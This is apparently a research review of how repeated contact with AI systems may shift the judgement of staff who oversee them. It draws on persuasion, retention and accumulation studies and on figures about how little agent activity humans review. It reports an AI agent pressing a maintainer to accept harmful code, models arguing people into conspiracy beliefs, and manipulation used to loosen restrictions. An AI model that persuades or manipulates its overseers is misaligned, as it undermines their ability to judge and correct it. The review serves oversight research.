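# Conversation length, repeated contact and attachment between AI systems and the staff who work with them

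## What prolonged contact is and how its effect is measured

Prolonged contact is repeated exchange between an AI system and the people who develop, operate, supervise or review it as part of their job (here called "staff"). For example, an engineer at an AI company might work with the same AI assistant every day for six months, writing code with it, asking it why tests fail and complaining to it about deadlines. Her manager might then ask her whether the assistant is safe enough to run with fewer restrictions. It is not yet known whether such contact changes how staff judge the system and, if so, which part of the contact is responsible.

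If the engineer answers yes, that doesn't necessarily mean something has gone wrong. She has watched the assistant fail many times and may know its weaknesses better than any outside tester. The worry is that the same six months may also have influenced her in ways unrelated to safety, and that she cannot separate the two effects by introspection.

A staff member's opinion matters more than an ordinary user's because staff decide which files and networks a system may reach, which tests it has to pass and whether the company releases it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping systems evade oversight among the possible harms of AI manipulation. In July 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) being tested by the UK AI Security Institute pressed a real software maintainer to accept harmful code and failed, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.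 That was brief contact with a stranger, so we can't learn from it what months of acquaintance would add.

Staff also see very little of the AI work they answer for. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) infer from company disclosures that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the leading AI companies, although senior staff still make the consequential release decisions. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week. People read about 50 of these, after automatic filtering and summarising by an AI system. The monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, of which people read at most 0.0001%.

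These are rough inferences from numbers the companies published for other purposes, and Anthropic's numbers cover only its most-used internal platform. The estimates include dedicated safety review but not engineers reading replies to their own questions. Still, they suggest a kind of contact that is easy to overlook, in which a safety reviewer may hardly converse with a system but spend her week reading what AI systems wrote about the conduct of other AI systems.

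### Units of contact

Exposure is the total contact a person has had with a system. Researchers can count it in turns (one message from the person and the system's reply), minutes, sessions or weeks. A session is one continuous conversation, which ends when the person takes a break or starts another.

"More contact" can mean more turns, minutes, sessions or weeks, and these don't always increase together. Sixty quick turns on a software bug may take twenty minutes, while three turns about a research plan may fill an afternoon. Each unit also corresponds to a different possible cause of any effect. More turns let the system make more arguments, more minutes may tire the person, and more sessions bring repetition. More weeks leave time for a habit to form, but also for the person to forget or to hear the other side from a colleague.

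Experiments control conversation length in different units. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the survey page moved participants on after 500 seconds of chat, however many messages they had sent. The persuasive conversations in the *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset come from volunteers who each had four weekly sessions of exactly ten turns, with the same model and topic throughout. Turns, sessions and weeks increased together for every volunteer, so if opinions differ between the first and fourth sessions, it is impossible to tell from the schedule alone which of the three was responsible.

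A model's context is the text it can read while it writes a reply, including the conversation so far, and it grows within a session. Stored memory is information about a person or earlier work that the software saves and gives to the model in later sessions. Without stored memory, the model starts the hundredth session with no more information about the engineer than it had in the first, though she remembers the previous ninety-nine. Stored memory lets the model refer to a remark she made in March. Two people may therefore have had the same number of sessions but quite different contact.

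The number of people who share the contact also matters. A system that talks to 400 employees for ten minutes each has a lot of contact with the company but very little with any one employee. A single reviewer who has 400 ten-minute sessions with the system has far more contact with it than any of those employees, but a company log that records only total hours would show the same figure in both cases.

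### Four effects that need different evidence

Persuasion is communication that changes what a person believes, prefers or does, by sound or unsound means. Suppose the assistant gives the engineer six reasons why it needs write access to a customer database, and she comes to agree. To show that the reasons persuaded her, we need to know what she would have thought without them. Nobody can observe that for one person, so persuasion research compares groups.

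Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading a person or by exploiting emotion, pressure or bias. Suppose two of the six reasons were false, and the model had the correct figures in its context. The engineer's opinion might move exactly as far as before, so a measure of opinion cannot detect the manipulation. Somebody has to check the messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, defined by a process that undermines the person's reasoning, with deception (deliberately causing false beliefs) as a special case. In rational persuasion, the person changes her mind only if the evidence holds up when she examines it. The boundary is disputed, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, and a reported rate of manipulation depends on where the researchers drew it.

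Reliance is acting on a system's output without checking it, with or without any attempt at persuasion. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers judged cases with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the aid, although it offered no arguments. Six readers are a small basis for a general claim, but the study shows that to measure reliance, researchers must know the right answers and count the errors. A questionnaire about trust in the aid would not have revealed the missed cancers.

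Attachment is an emotional bond. An attached person seeks the system's company, turns to it for comfort and feels distress at losing it. Attachment is most familiar from companion systems, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. A reviewer might open the work assistant on a Sunday to talk over a family quarrel, and later be upset when the company retires that model. His rating of its safety might stay the same throughout, and neither opinion scales nor a count of his errors would show his attachment. Evidence of attachment has to come from what people do over weeks or months, and from how they react when they lose the system.

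Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to, can contribute to any of these effects. Most persuasion experiments are poorly suited to studying it because they give the model a side to argue. A sycophantic model instead takes the person's side, and may make them more certain of a view they already held.

### How experiments measure persuasion

The largest of these experiments illustrates the basic design. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Each participant first rated three statements about an issue from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them of a set position, and others to a control group with no persuasive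 conversation. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again.

The persuasive effect is the average rating after treatment in the group that had the persuasive conversation, minus the average in the control group. If those averages are 62 and 53, the effect is 9 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, such as patience or mood. The control group is needed because ratings also change without persuasion, for example when people read a statement more carefully the second time or guess what the researchers hope to see.

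A before-and-after score can mislead badly without that comparison. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, let the first rating decide which side the model argues. At 50 or below it argues for the statement, and above 50 it argues against. They then compute

change = (rating after − rating before) × s,

where s is 1 if the model argued for the statement and −1 if it argued against, so that a positive number always means movement in the model's direction. Now take a participant who carelessly enters 20 when 35 is nearer her real view. Her second rating will probably be higher whatever the model writes, and the formula counts the difference as persuasion. Moore and colleagues have a control group to catch this, whose members rated one statement while they discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are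 better than cats. Only nine people were in it, however, so the estimate of ordinary drift is rough.

The same team also asked for a rating after every message from the model, since two ratings show that a belief changed but not when. The extra ratings are useful for studying conversation length, but they may also affect the answers, because people who have just typed a number may stick to it to look consistent.

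Control groups differ in what they hold constant, which matters when measuring the effect of prolonged contact. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the control group watched an unrelated video or, for one of the issues, sometimes browsed a blank page. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), control participants used the same interface as the treatment group to chat with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. A chat control isolates the effect of the arguments. But if friendly conversation by itself makes people more willing to trust a system, comparing the groups won't show that effect, because both had a conversation. A study of bonds between staff and an assistant would need a control group with less contact, or none.

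Giving a rating on a scale requires no sacrifice from the participant, so some studies measure compliance, the share of people who do what the system asks. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* includes petition signatures and donations among its outcomes. One of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) involved donations of real money to the charity Save the Children. If 30% of the treated group sign a petition and 20% of the control group do, the effect is 10 percentage points. The nearest equivalent among staff would be the share of reviewers who approve a change they should refuse. A petition is only a loose proxy for this, because signing requires little of the person and breaks no professional duty.

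Researchers test whether an effect lasts by asking participants the same questions again weeks later. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains, so if an effect of 10 points has shrunk to 4, retention is 40%. This measure can mislead if the people who drop out differ from those who stay. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants between assignment and the final rating, with some evidence that the losses differed across conditions. When they repeated the analysis using each missing person's first rating as their final one, the main results held. For their follow-up after a month, they compared only people who had answered both times. A six-month study of employees would lose far more people, and those who dislike the system might well drop out first.

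Staff's denials that an assistant has influenced their judgement are weak evidence, even when sincere, although asking them would be simpler than other measures. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which experienced estate agents valued houses after seeing a listing price that the researchers had manipulated. The price shifted their valuations as much as it shifted those of students. The students admitted the influence, but the agents largely denied it and cited the features of the property.

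### Why self-chosen length cannot show cause

In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could stop after two turns and still collect their full fee, or continue for up to ten. They stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers randomised the model, its rhetorical strategy and several other things, but the participants decided how long to talk. The experiment can therefore show that short conversations persuade, but not that additional turns made them more persuasive.

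Suppose half the participants are curious about politics. Their opinions shift 12 points in the first three turns, and they keep chatting until the ninth because they enjoy it. The others shift 4 points in three turns and leave. A chart of these results would show the long talkers shifting three times as far as the short talkers, although turns four to nine changed nobody's mind. Conversely, if stubborn people stay longest to argue, longer conversations can seem no more persuasive even when every turn has some effect. Adjusting statistically for traits such as age or initial opinion helps only if those traits were recorded.

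Researchers can address self-selection by randomising conversation length. They could assign some people to four turns and others to twelve, then compare the groups as assigned, including people who quit early, because excluding them would reintroduce self-selection. Moore and colleagues fixed the length at four turns in their standard condition, which removed participants' choice but left no second length for comparison.

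Outside experiments, people can nearly always choose how much they talk to an AI system. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the Hackenburg study, acknowledges that it is unclear whether people would hold such sustained, information-heavy conversations by choice. Staff spend those hours as part of their job. Two hours a day over 125 working days comes to 15,000 minutes, more than 1,600 times the study's average conversation of about nine minutes, so any claim about the engineer based on conversations of that length is an extrapolation.

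Staff also have some choice in how much they use an assistant. Engineers who like it probably use it more, and those who distrust it may ask for other work. If a survey found that heavy users considered the system safer, contact might have had no effect, or the heavy users might be right. To separate these possibilities, a company could randomly assign staff to heavy or light use for some months, then have both groups review the same systems, in which researchers had planted known flaws. If heavy users approved more systems and missed more of the flaws, that would be evidence that contact had impaired their judgement. If they approved more but missed fewer, they had probably learned something.

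## What further turns add within one conversation

Suppose someone instructs a model to persuade the engineer that it needs write access to the customer database. In its first message, the model has to guess why she is reluctant. It may spend three paragraphs on the time she would save, when her only worry is that nobody could undo a bad write. Her reply reveals this, so the model can discuss backups in its second message. By the fifth turn, it may have answered three of her objections and given her more facts than would fit in one message. By the tenth, she may have agreed that read access is harmless, and then that write access to a test copy is too, which makes the final request look like a small step.

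Later turns could therefore increase persuasion by letting the model learn the person's reasons, answer her objections, supply more facts and collect small agreements. Researchers have tested the supply of facts most thoroughly, and have partly tested learning the person's reasons. The experiments below test answers to objections only in combination with other parts of a conversation, and they barely test small agreements.

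### One message against a conversation

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to a model. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points further than GPT-4o's static message did, a gain of 41%. With GPT-4.5 the gain was 3.6 points, or 52%. Based on these percentages, the static messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10, so a single message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

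Participants chose when to stop after the second turn, so this gain is the effect of being offered a conversation, not of any particular number of turns. Seven replies from a model also usually run to far more than 200 words, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra text. The gain was about as large as the difference between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, whose conversations moved opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 points.

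Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) made the two formats more alike in *Just the Facts*. US adults each named a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. In the second of two experiments, with 903 people, GPT-5.2 either argued against the theory in a dialogue or wrote one message tailored to the person's belief, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. More people dropped out of the dialogue group (5.1%) than the single-message group (0.8%), but counting all dropouts as unchanged gives effects of 12.5 and 10.3 points, nearly the same ratio.

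Participants had explained their belief before the model argued with them, so even a single message could address their stated reasons. Under those conditions, further turns accounted for perhaps a fifth of the effect, and possibly none of it.

Drawing out a person's reasons during the conversation seems to do little to make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving models information about the participant added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average. They also tried a prompt based on deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's views at length before arguing. Models with this prompt persuaded less than models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Listening might still help in a longer conversation, since in one of about seven turns, each turn spent on questions leaves one fewer for arguments.

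The same study comes closest to testing how well a model adapts its replies. The researchers trained a second model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much each possible reply would change the person's belief. At every turn, they used it to select the reply with the largest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. This raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points for openly available models, but by only 0.6 for commercial ones such as GPT-4.5. But the selected replies also contained more factual claims, so the gain may have come from those rather than from a better fit to the person's objections.

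The only evidence on whether small agreements lead to larger ones is participants' impressions. In the donation experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people chatted with an AI or a professional canvasser and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence over a control conversation, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Participants rated the AI 12.6 points higher on "commitment escalation", building up from small commitments to larger ones. But they also rated it higher on the other six techniques in the questionnaire, so the ratings may only reflect that they felt convinced. A proper test would have the model ask one group for a series of small steps and another group only for the donation, while giving both groups the same facts.

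### How much depends on information

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight prompts, such as instructions to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or supply facts and evidence. The prompt to supply facts worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation. On a sample, its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that AI companies had trained for release.

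These figures call for some caution because the researchers randomised the prompt, not the number of claims, and a model told to supply facts may also sound more confident or write more. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, but its margin of error ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

The extra information was also less reliable. When prompted to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The share of claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%, which implies nine or ten inaccurate claims in a typical conversation. Across the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

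The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making so many claims.

Costello and colleagues tested how much information matters by removing it from some of the conversations in their first experiment, which had 1,290 people. The standard dialogue, in which GPT-4 sent three messages, reduced belief in the theory by 10.9 points. In another group, the model still said the theory was false, but it could not use evidence or reasoned counterargument, so it used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy instead. Belief fell by only 3.8 points, some of which may be ordinary drift. The two versions scored about the same on rapport and common ground, so several turns of friendly disagreement had little effect by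 themselves. Because the second version removed specific facts, cited sources and logical rebuttal together, we can't tell which of them mattered most.

For someone who believes a particular conspiracy theory, though, a few relevant facts may persuade as well as a long list. In a third version of the dialogue, the model kept its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive. This cut the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the claims from 26 to 18, with no detectable loss of effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, but the estimated effect was larger for the short version.

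In the comparison of AI with expert persuaders, AI moved people's political opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary survey participants did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. Forty-three of them returned for a second round after roughly eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, the AI still moved people further than the debaters did, but by a smaller margin.

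The second round also included an AI that had to write messages of human length at human speed. It lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters.

| Persuader in the second round | Words per message | Delay before each message | Turns | Checkable claims per conversation | Shortfall against unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | about 4.6 | 4.1 points |
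| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | about 12 | 4.2 points |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 second | 6.5 | about 37 | none |

(The claim count for the debaters follows from the reported increase after coaching, of about 1.6 claims or 54%.)

The two AI conditions had almost the same number of turns, but in the constrained condition each turn contained less and arrived more slowly, which reduced the effect of about 14 points by 4.2. A shorter conversation is unlikely to explain the loss, because 6.4 turns with a delay of 92 seconds add up to nearly ten minutes of waiting. So persuasion falls when the number of turns stays constant but their content shrinks. The participants' ratings fit this explanation. In the constrained condition, their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each dropped by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood dropped by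 about 7.

However, the constraint changed message length and speed together. Readers may have less time to think of counterarguments when a long reply arrives immediately than when they wait for a slow one. That could explain part of the difference even if the number of facts had no effect.

The debaters' row in the table is also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. They made fewer than half as many claims as the constrained AI, in fewer turns, and persuaded just as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the number of claims explains 89% of the variation in effect across 13 conditions. But when the analysis includes the constrained AI, humans appear about 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims, though the margin of error just includes zero. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or perhaps a person who types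 slowly seems more sincere than an AI made to type slowly.

Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. An engineer should do better when the claims concern her own system. Still, checking 37 claims from one conversation at five minutes each would take her about three hours, so she is more likely to check a handful and accept the rest.

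### Where in a conversation beliefs move

Moore and colleagues collected ratings after each message, which help to show when beliefs changed. They analysed 255 dialogues in which GPT-5 tried to persuade people on their platform, PersuasionTrace. Most dialogues had the standard four turns, but in 106 of them people discussed a personal decision, such as whether to leave a job, for two to ten turns.

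The researchers sorted 84 of the resulting belief records into two groups by shape. In 44, belief barely moved at any point. In the other 40, it moved a lot early on, drifted part of the way back and then settled. The average final change in the second group was about eleven times that in the first. A smooth average curve would therefore describe hardly anyone. If half the participants don't respond and the other half respond to the first message or two, the average rises early and then flattens, which an analyst might mistake for a gradual process in each person.

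Some of the early movement in ratings could be an artefact. A participant who corrects a careless first rating will probably do so right after the first message, which looks like early persuasion. If people then stick to the ratings they have given, the later part of the curve flattens too. Both problems would make persuasion seem to happen earlier than it does.

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of experiment. They recruited 480 people in Japan for five-turn conversations in which GPT-4.1 encouraged healthier eating. Among the 120 people who talked to the persuading model alone, acceptance rose after the first turn, but the changes from the third turn to the fourth and from the fourth to the fifth were not statistically significant. With 120 people, a small continuing rise could easily go undetected. Few people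 would deny that balanced meals are good for them, so the model may also have run out of useful things to add by the third turn.

A second AI agent, called Yuu, joined other participants in this experiment as a fellow target of persuasion. Yuu raised doubts at first and, in two of the conditions, agreed in the third turn. Participants' acceptance increased at that point. They changed their attitudes less when Yuu remained unconvinced throughout.

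This finding complicates the emphasis on information, because Yuu's agreement swayed people midway through a conversation without adding any evidence about nutrition. An early plateau may therefore mean only that the persuader has stopped offering new facts or social signals, not that the person can no longer be persuaded. Staff may well encounter this kind of agreement, for example when a reviewer reads a discussion in which one AI agent endorses another's plan.

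Simulations suggest that some models might keep getting more persuasive over more turns. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), five models tried to change a simulated person's mind in six-turn debates. Another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, played the person from a written profile and scored the conversation after every turn. Scores rose throughout for stronger persuaders but levelled off for weaker ones, and smaller models sometimes repeated themselves.

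No human belief changed in those six-turn debates, so they are evidence about how models write and how another model scores the result. In a separate check, Han and colleagues compared the simulation with 50 conversations held by five people. Scores for human and simulated participants correlated at 0.45 to 0.50, which is too weak to establish the shape of a curve.

Simulated people can also make long conversations look more powerful than they are, if they give way to repetition. Moore and colleagues tested ordinary language models as stand-ins for participants, using a persuader that only repeated, turn after turn, that the statement was true or false. The stand-ins shifted further in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. The simulation in Ψ-Bench used a different model and detailed profiles, so it may not have this problem, but the rising scores of its best persuaders need confirmation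 with human participants.

### The likely shape of the curve

None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to four turns and others to ten. The closest they come is comparing a single message with a conversation, so the effects of other lengths have to be inferred. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues and of Costello and colleagues, a single message produced between two-thirds and four-fifths of the effect of a full conversation. The turn-by-turn records from Moore and colleagues and from Sasaki and Inaba also show most of the change near the start.

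The best guess is therefore an early plateau in conversations of up to ten turns about a single claim. A steady rise, in which the tenth turn adds as much as the second, fits the evidence poorly. The shape beyond ten turns is unknown. These studies used short tasks with strangers, and a plateau at turn five doesn't rule out a slow rise over the next fifty turns.

Turns seem to matter mainly because they carry information. Removing the evidence reduced the effect far more than removing the dialogue, and an AI that sent shorter, slower messages had much less effect over the same number of turns. But turns probably also have some effect beyond the information they carry. A tailored message was slightly less effective than a dialogue, though the difference may be due to chance, and Yuu's change of mind influenced people without giving them any new facts. A cleaner test would be to write out all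 the facts in advance and randomly assign people to receive them in one message or over two, five or ten turns. If the groups ended up with the same opinion, the number of turns would have no effect of its own.

Even firm evidence that persuasion on a single claim levels off would offer limited reassurance about staff, because their long conversations are rarely about one claim. In sixty turns, the engineer might settle twenty separate questions with the assistant, such as which test to skip and whether a warning matters. If her view on each question shifts mostly in the first turn or two, a long session could change her judgement a great deal in total, even though extending any single argument adds little.

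## How long changed beliefs last and whether repeated sessions add up

Months of conversations can change a belief more than a single afternoon only if some of the change lasts from one conversation to the next. Suppose the assistant shifts the engineer's opinion of a warning by 10 points on a Monday. If most of that shift remains a month later, their next conversation about the warning can move her opinion further, but if none of it remains, they start again from her original opinion. The total change also depends on whether she is as easy to persuade the tenth time as she was the first.

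### What remains after a month or two

One month after the first of their three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same political issues again. Participants retained 36% of the immediate effect of their first conversation with GPT-4o and 42% of the effect of their second. Based on figures in the published version of the study, the immediate effect was about 9 points, slightly below the earlier estimate, so between 3 and 4 points remained after a month.

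A similar share of the change lasted in an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved roughly 2 to 4 points towards them, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More than a month later, Lin and colleagues estimated that 34% of the change remained, with a margin of error from 23% to 44%.

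The researchers estimated the 34% from individual changes in opinion. For each participant, they compared the change during the conversation with the change from the start of the experiment to the follow-up a month later. On average, each point of the first change went with 0.34 points of the second, so someone who moved 10 points during the conversation would be expected to remain 3.4 points from where she began. Comparing the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups at follow-up is more direct but can easily miss a small remaining effect. In the researchers' simulations, that comparison detected an effect in 41% of cases and the individual method in 85%.

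But careless first ratings can distort the individual method's results. The participant described earlier, who enters 20 when her real view is 35, will probably enter 35 both after the conversation and a month later, so the method counts her as having moved 15 points and stayed there. Lin and colleagues adjust for the first rating, which reduces the problem but can't remove it, because the data can't distinguish a careless 20 from a considered one. Their simulations don't test for this error, because the simulated participants always report their starting opinion accurately.

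Comparing the groups gave a retention of 26%, but the sample was too small to distinguish that from zero. The pro-Harris chatbot still had a detectable effect of about 3 percentage points on people's stated intention to vote for Harris, but the corresponding effect for Trump had disappeared. About 16% of participants did not return for the follow-up. If they had all gone back to their original opinions, the individual method would give a retention of 25% instead of 34%.

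In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) argue that the persistence of a third of the effect is evidence against the suspicion that the initial shifts were volatile and inconsequential. The shifts do seem to have been more than a passing mood, but a third of 2 to 4 points is only about one point. The shifts of more than 10 points in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure would have been a better test of durability, but Lin and colleagues report a follow-up only for the presidential candidates.

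Changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted much better. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory. Participants first explained their belief, as in the same team's later *Just the Facts*. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds lasting about eight minutes in total. Belief fell by about 20% across two experiments. In the first, it fell 16.8 points further than in the control group. After the conversation, 27% of treated participants rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

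The researchers contacted the participants in this first experiment after ten days and again after two months. Average belief had not detectably changed since the end of the conversation, and the margin of error at two months makes a loss of more than about 2 points unlikely. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points, or 76% of its original size.

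### Why retention differs

Dropout can't explain the difference between the election and conspiracy results. The two studies lost similar shares of their participants, and under the same pessimistic assumption about the people who dropped out, retention was 25% in the election study and 76% in the conspiracy study. The individual method that Lin and colleagues used can't explain the difference either, because careless first ratings would make retention look too high, not too low.

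The difference in subject matter is a more likely explanation. An American who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot in late summer 2024 spent the next month of the election campaign hearing the other side's case from television, relatives and neighbours. Someone who had just given up a theory about the moon landing probably heard much less that would make them believe it again.

Evidence may also play a different role in the two kinds of belief. A conspiracy theory often rests on a few specific observations, such as a flag that seems to wave where there is no wind. Once the AI has explained why the flag moved, a person will find it hard to see the movement as suspicious again. A preference for a candidate, however, combines dozens of considerations, and a fact about tax policy adds one more. As she forgets that fact, the others determine her opinion again.

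The AI was also usually arguing for the truth about the conspiracy theories, so a participant who looked up its claims afterwards would tend to find support for them, while on most political issues she would find support for both sides. None of the three studies compared political opinions and conspiracy beliefs in a single experiment, so these explanations remain guesses.

If the assistant gives the engineer a convincing answer to a narrow factual question, such as whether a test failed because of a timing error, she may believe it for good, because nobody in the office has any reason to argue against it. Her colleagues will go on disagreeing about broader judgements, such as whether the assistant is safe enough to run with fewer restrictions. I therefore expect her opinions on small technical matters to last longer than her overall opinion of the system. That is only partly reassuring,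 since her overall opinion presumably depends on many of the small ones.

Beliefs that matter a lot to someone may also change less to begin with. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found an effect of only about 6 points among participants who rated their conspiracy theory as most important to their understanding of the world. Some of an engineer's professional judgements may matter that much to her, but probably not her view of every warning and test.

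### Correcting a belief that an AI created

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. They asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued either for or against it. In the first of three experiments, which used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version had similar effects, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9.

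The people who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the AI had misled them, and had a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims one by one. This correction reduced belief by 17.7 points in the first experiment and by 14.6 points with the standard model, in both cases to below its starting level.

So people can give up a false belief that an AI has just given them. But the correction came in the same sitting, before participants had told anyone about the theory or made a decision based on it. It also combined an admission of deception with a detailed rebuttal, so we can't tell what effect either would have had alone. Some participants may have lowered their ratings only because the researchers had made it clear which answer was right.

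An engineer who accepted a false explanation in March might have based three other decisions on it by June. Correcting the explanation would not automatically correct those decisions. Someone would also have to discover that the explanation was false, whereas the researchers in the experiment knew from the start which conversations were misleading.

Before the correction, participants had noticed little wrong. In the first experiment, people who heard the AI argue for the theory rated its arguments as stronger, and the AI as more informative and collaborative, than people who heard it argue against the theory. Their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 in the other group.

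If the deception goes undetected, that increase in trust might make the next conversation more persuasive. In the earlier study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people who trusted AI more at the outset changed their beliefs more. But those people may also differ from others in many other ways, and a rise of half a point on a questionnaire may not last until the next session.

### A worked example of accumulation

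A short calculation shows how much retention matters when sessions repeat. It is an illustration with invented inputs, not an estimate of what happens to staff. Let each session shift an opinion by s points, and let a share r of whatever has accumulated survive until the next session. The total just after the first session is s. By the second session this has shrunk to sr, and the new session adds another s, giving s + sr. The total just after session n is

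s + sr + sr² + … + srⁿ⁻¹ = s(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

If each session shifts a belief by 10 points (s) and 40% of the total shift remains a month later (r = 0.4), the totals after the first four monthly sessions are 10, 14, 15.6 and 16.2 points. The total can never exceed s/(1 − r), or 16.7 points, because at that level a month of forgetting removes as much as a session adds.

To predict the effect of weekly sessions, we need to know how much of the change survives a week, which a follow-up after a month doesn't measure. If decay is exponential, meaning the same share disappears each week, then 81% must survive each week to leave 40% after 30 days. The totals after each of four weekly sessions are then 10, 18, 25 and 30 points. The final total is almost twice that of four monthly sessions, because there is less time to forget between sessions.

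The formula gives impossible results if sessions are more frequent still. With daily sessions, 97% of the change remains from one day to the next, so the total approaches 332 points on a 100-point scale. A person who started at 50 would pass the top of the scale on the sixth day. So s has to shrink as the person nears the top, and it probably shrinks well before that, since the people who are easiest to persuade will already have changed their minds.

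A simple repair is to assume that each session moves the person's opinion a fifth of the remaining distance to the top of the scale. Someone who starts at 50 still moves 10 points in the first session. If she is x points above her starting position before a later session, that session adds a fifth of 50 − x, which leaves her 10 + 0.8x points above it. The formula therefore stays the same, except that 0.8r replaces r.

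| Time between sessions | Share surviving to the next session | Four sessions, constant shift | Long-run limit, constant shift | Four sessions, shrinking shift | Long-run limit, shrinking shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 40% | 16 points | 17 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| A week | 81% | 30 points | 52 points | 23 points | 28 points |
| A day | 97% | 38 points | 332 points (impossible) | 28 points | 45 points |

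The repair hardly changes the monthly figures but greatly reduces the others. After four sessions, the weekly schedule still gives about one and a half times the monthly total.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that decay is exponential. If people instead lose 60% of the shift within a few days and keep the rest permanently, retention after a month is still 40%, but each session has a lasting effect of 4 points. Four sessions then give 22 points whether they are a week or a month apart, and every further session adds another 4 if the shift per session stays constant. If nothing decays, as the conspiracy results suggest for some beliefs, four sessions give 40 points.

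All these versions also assume that each session brings something new. If the assistant repeats last month's arguments, it may only remind the engineer of what she has forgotten, and the total would return to 10 points each time but go no higher. This is plausible because, in single conversations, beliefs tended to settle after the first turn or two, and one group moved again only when a second AI agent changed its mind. A persuader with only a few good arguments would then gain little from further sessions.

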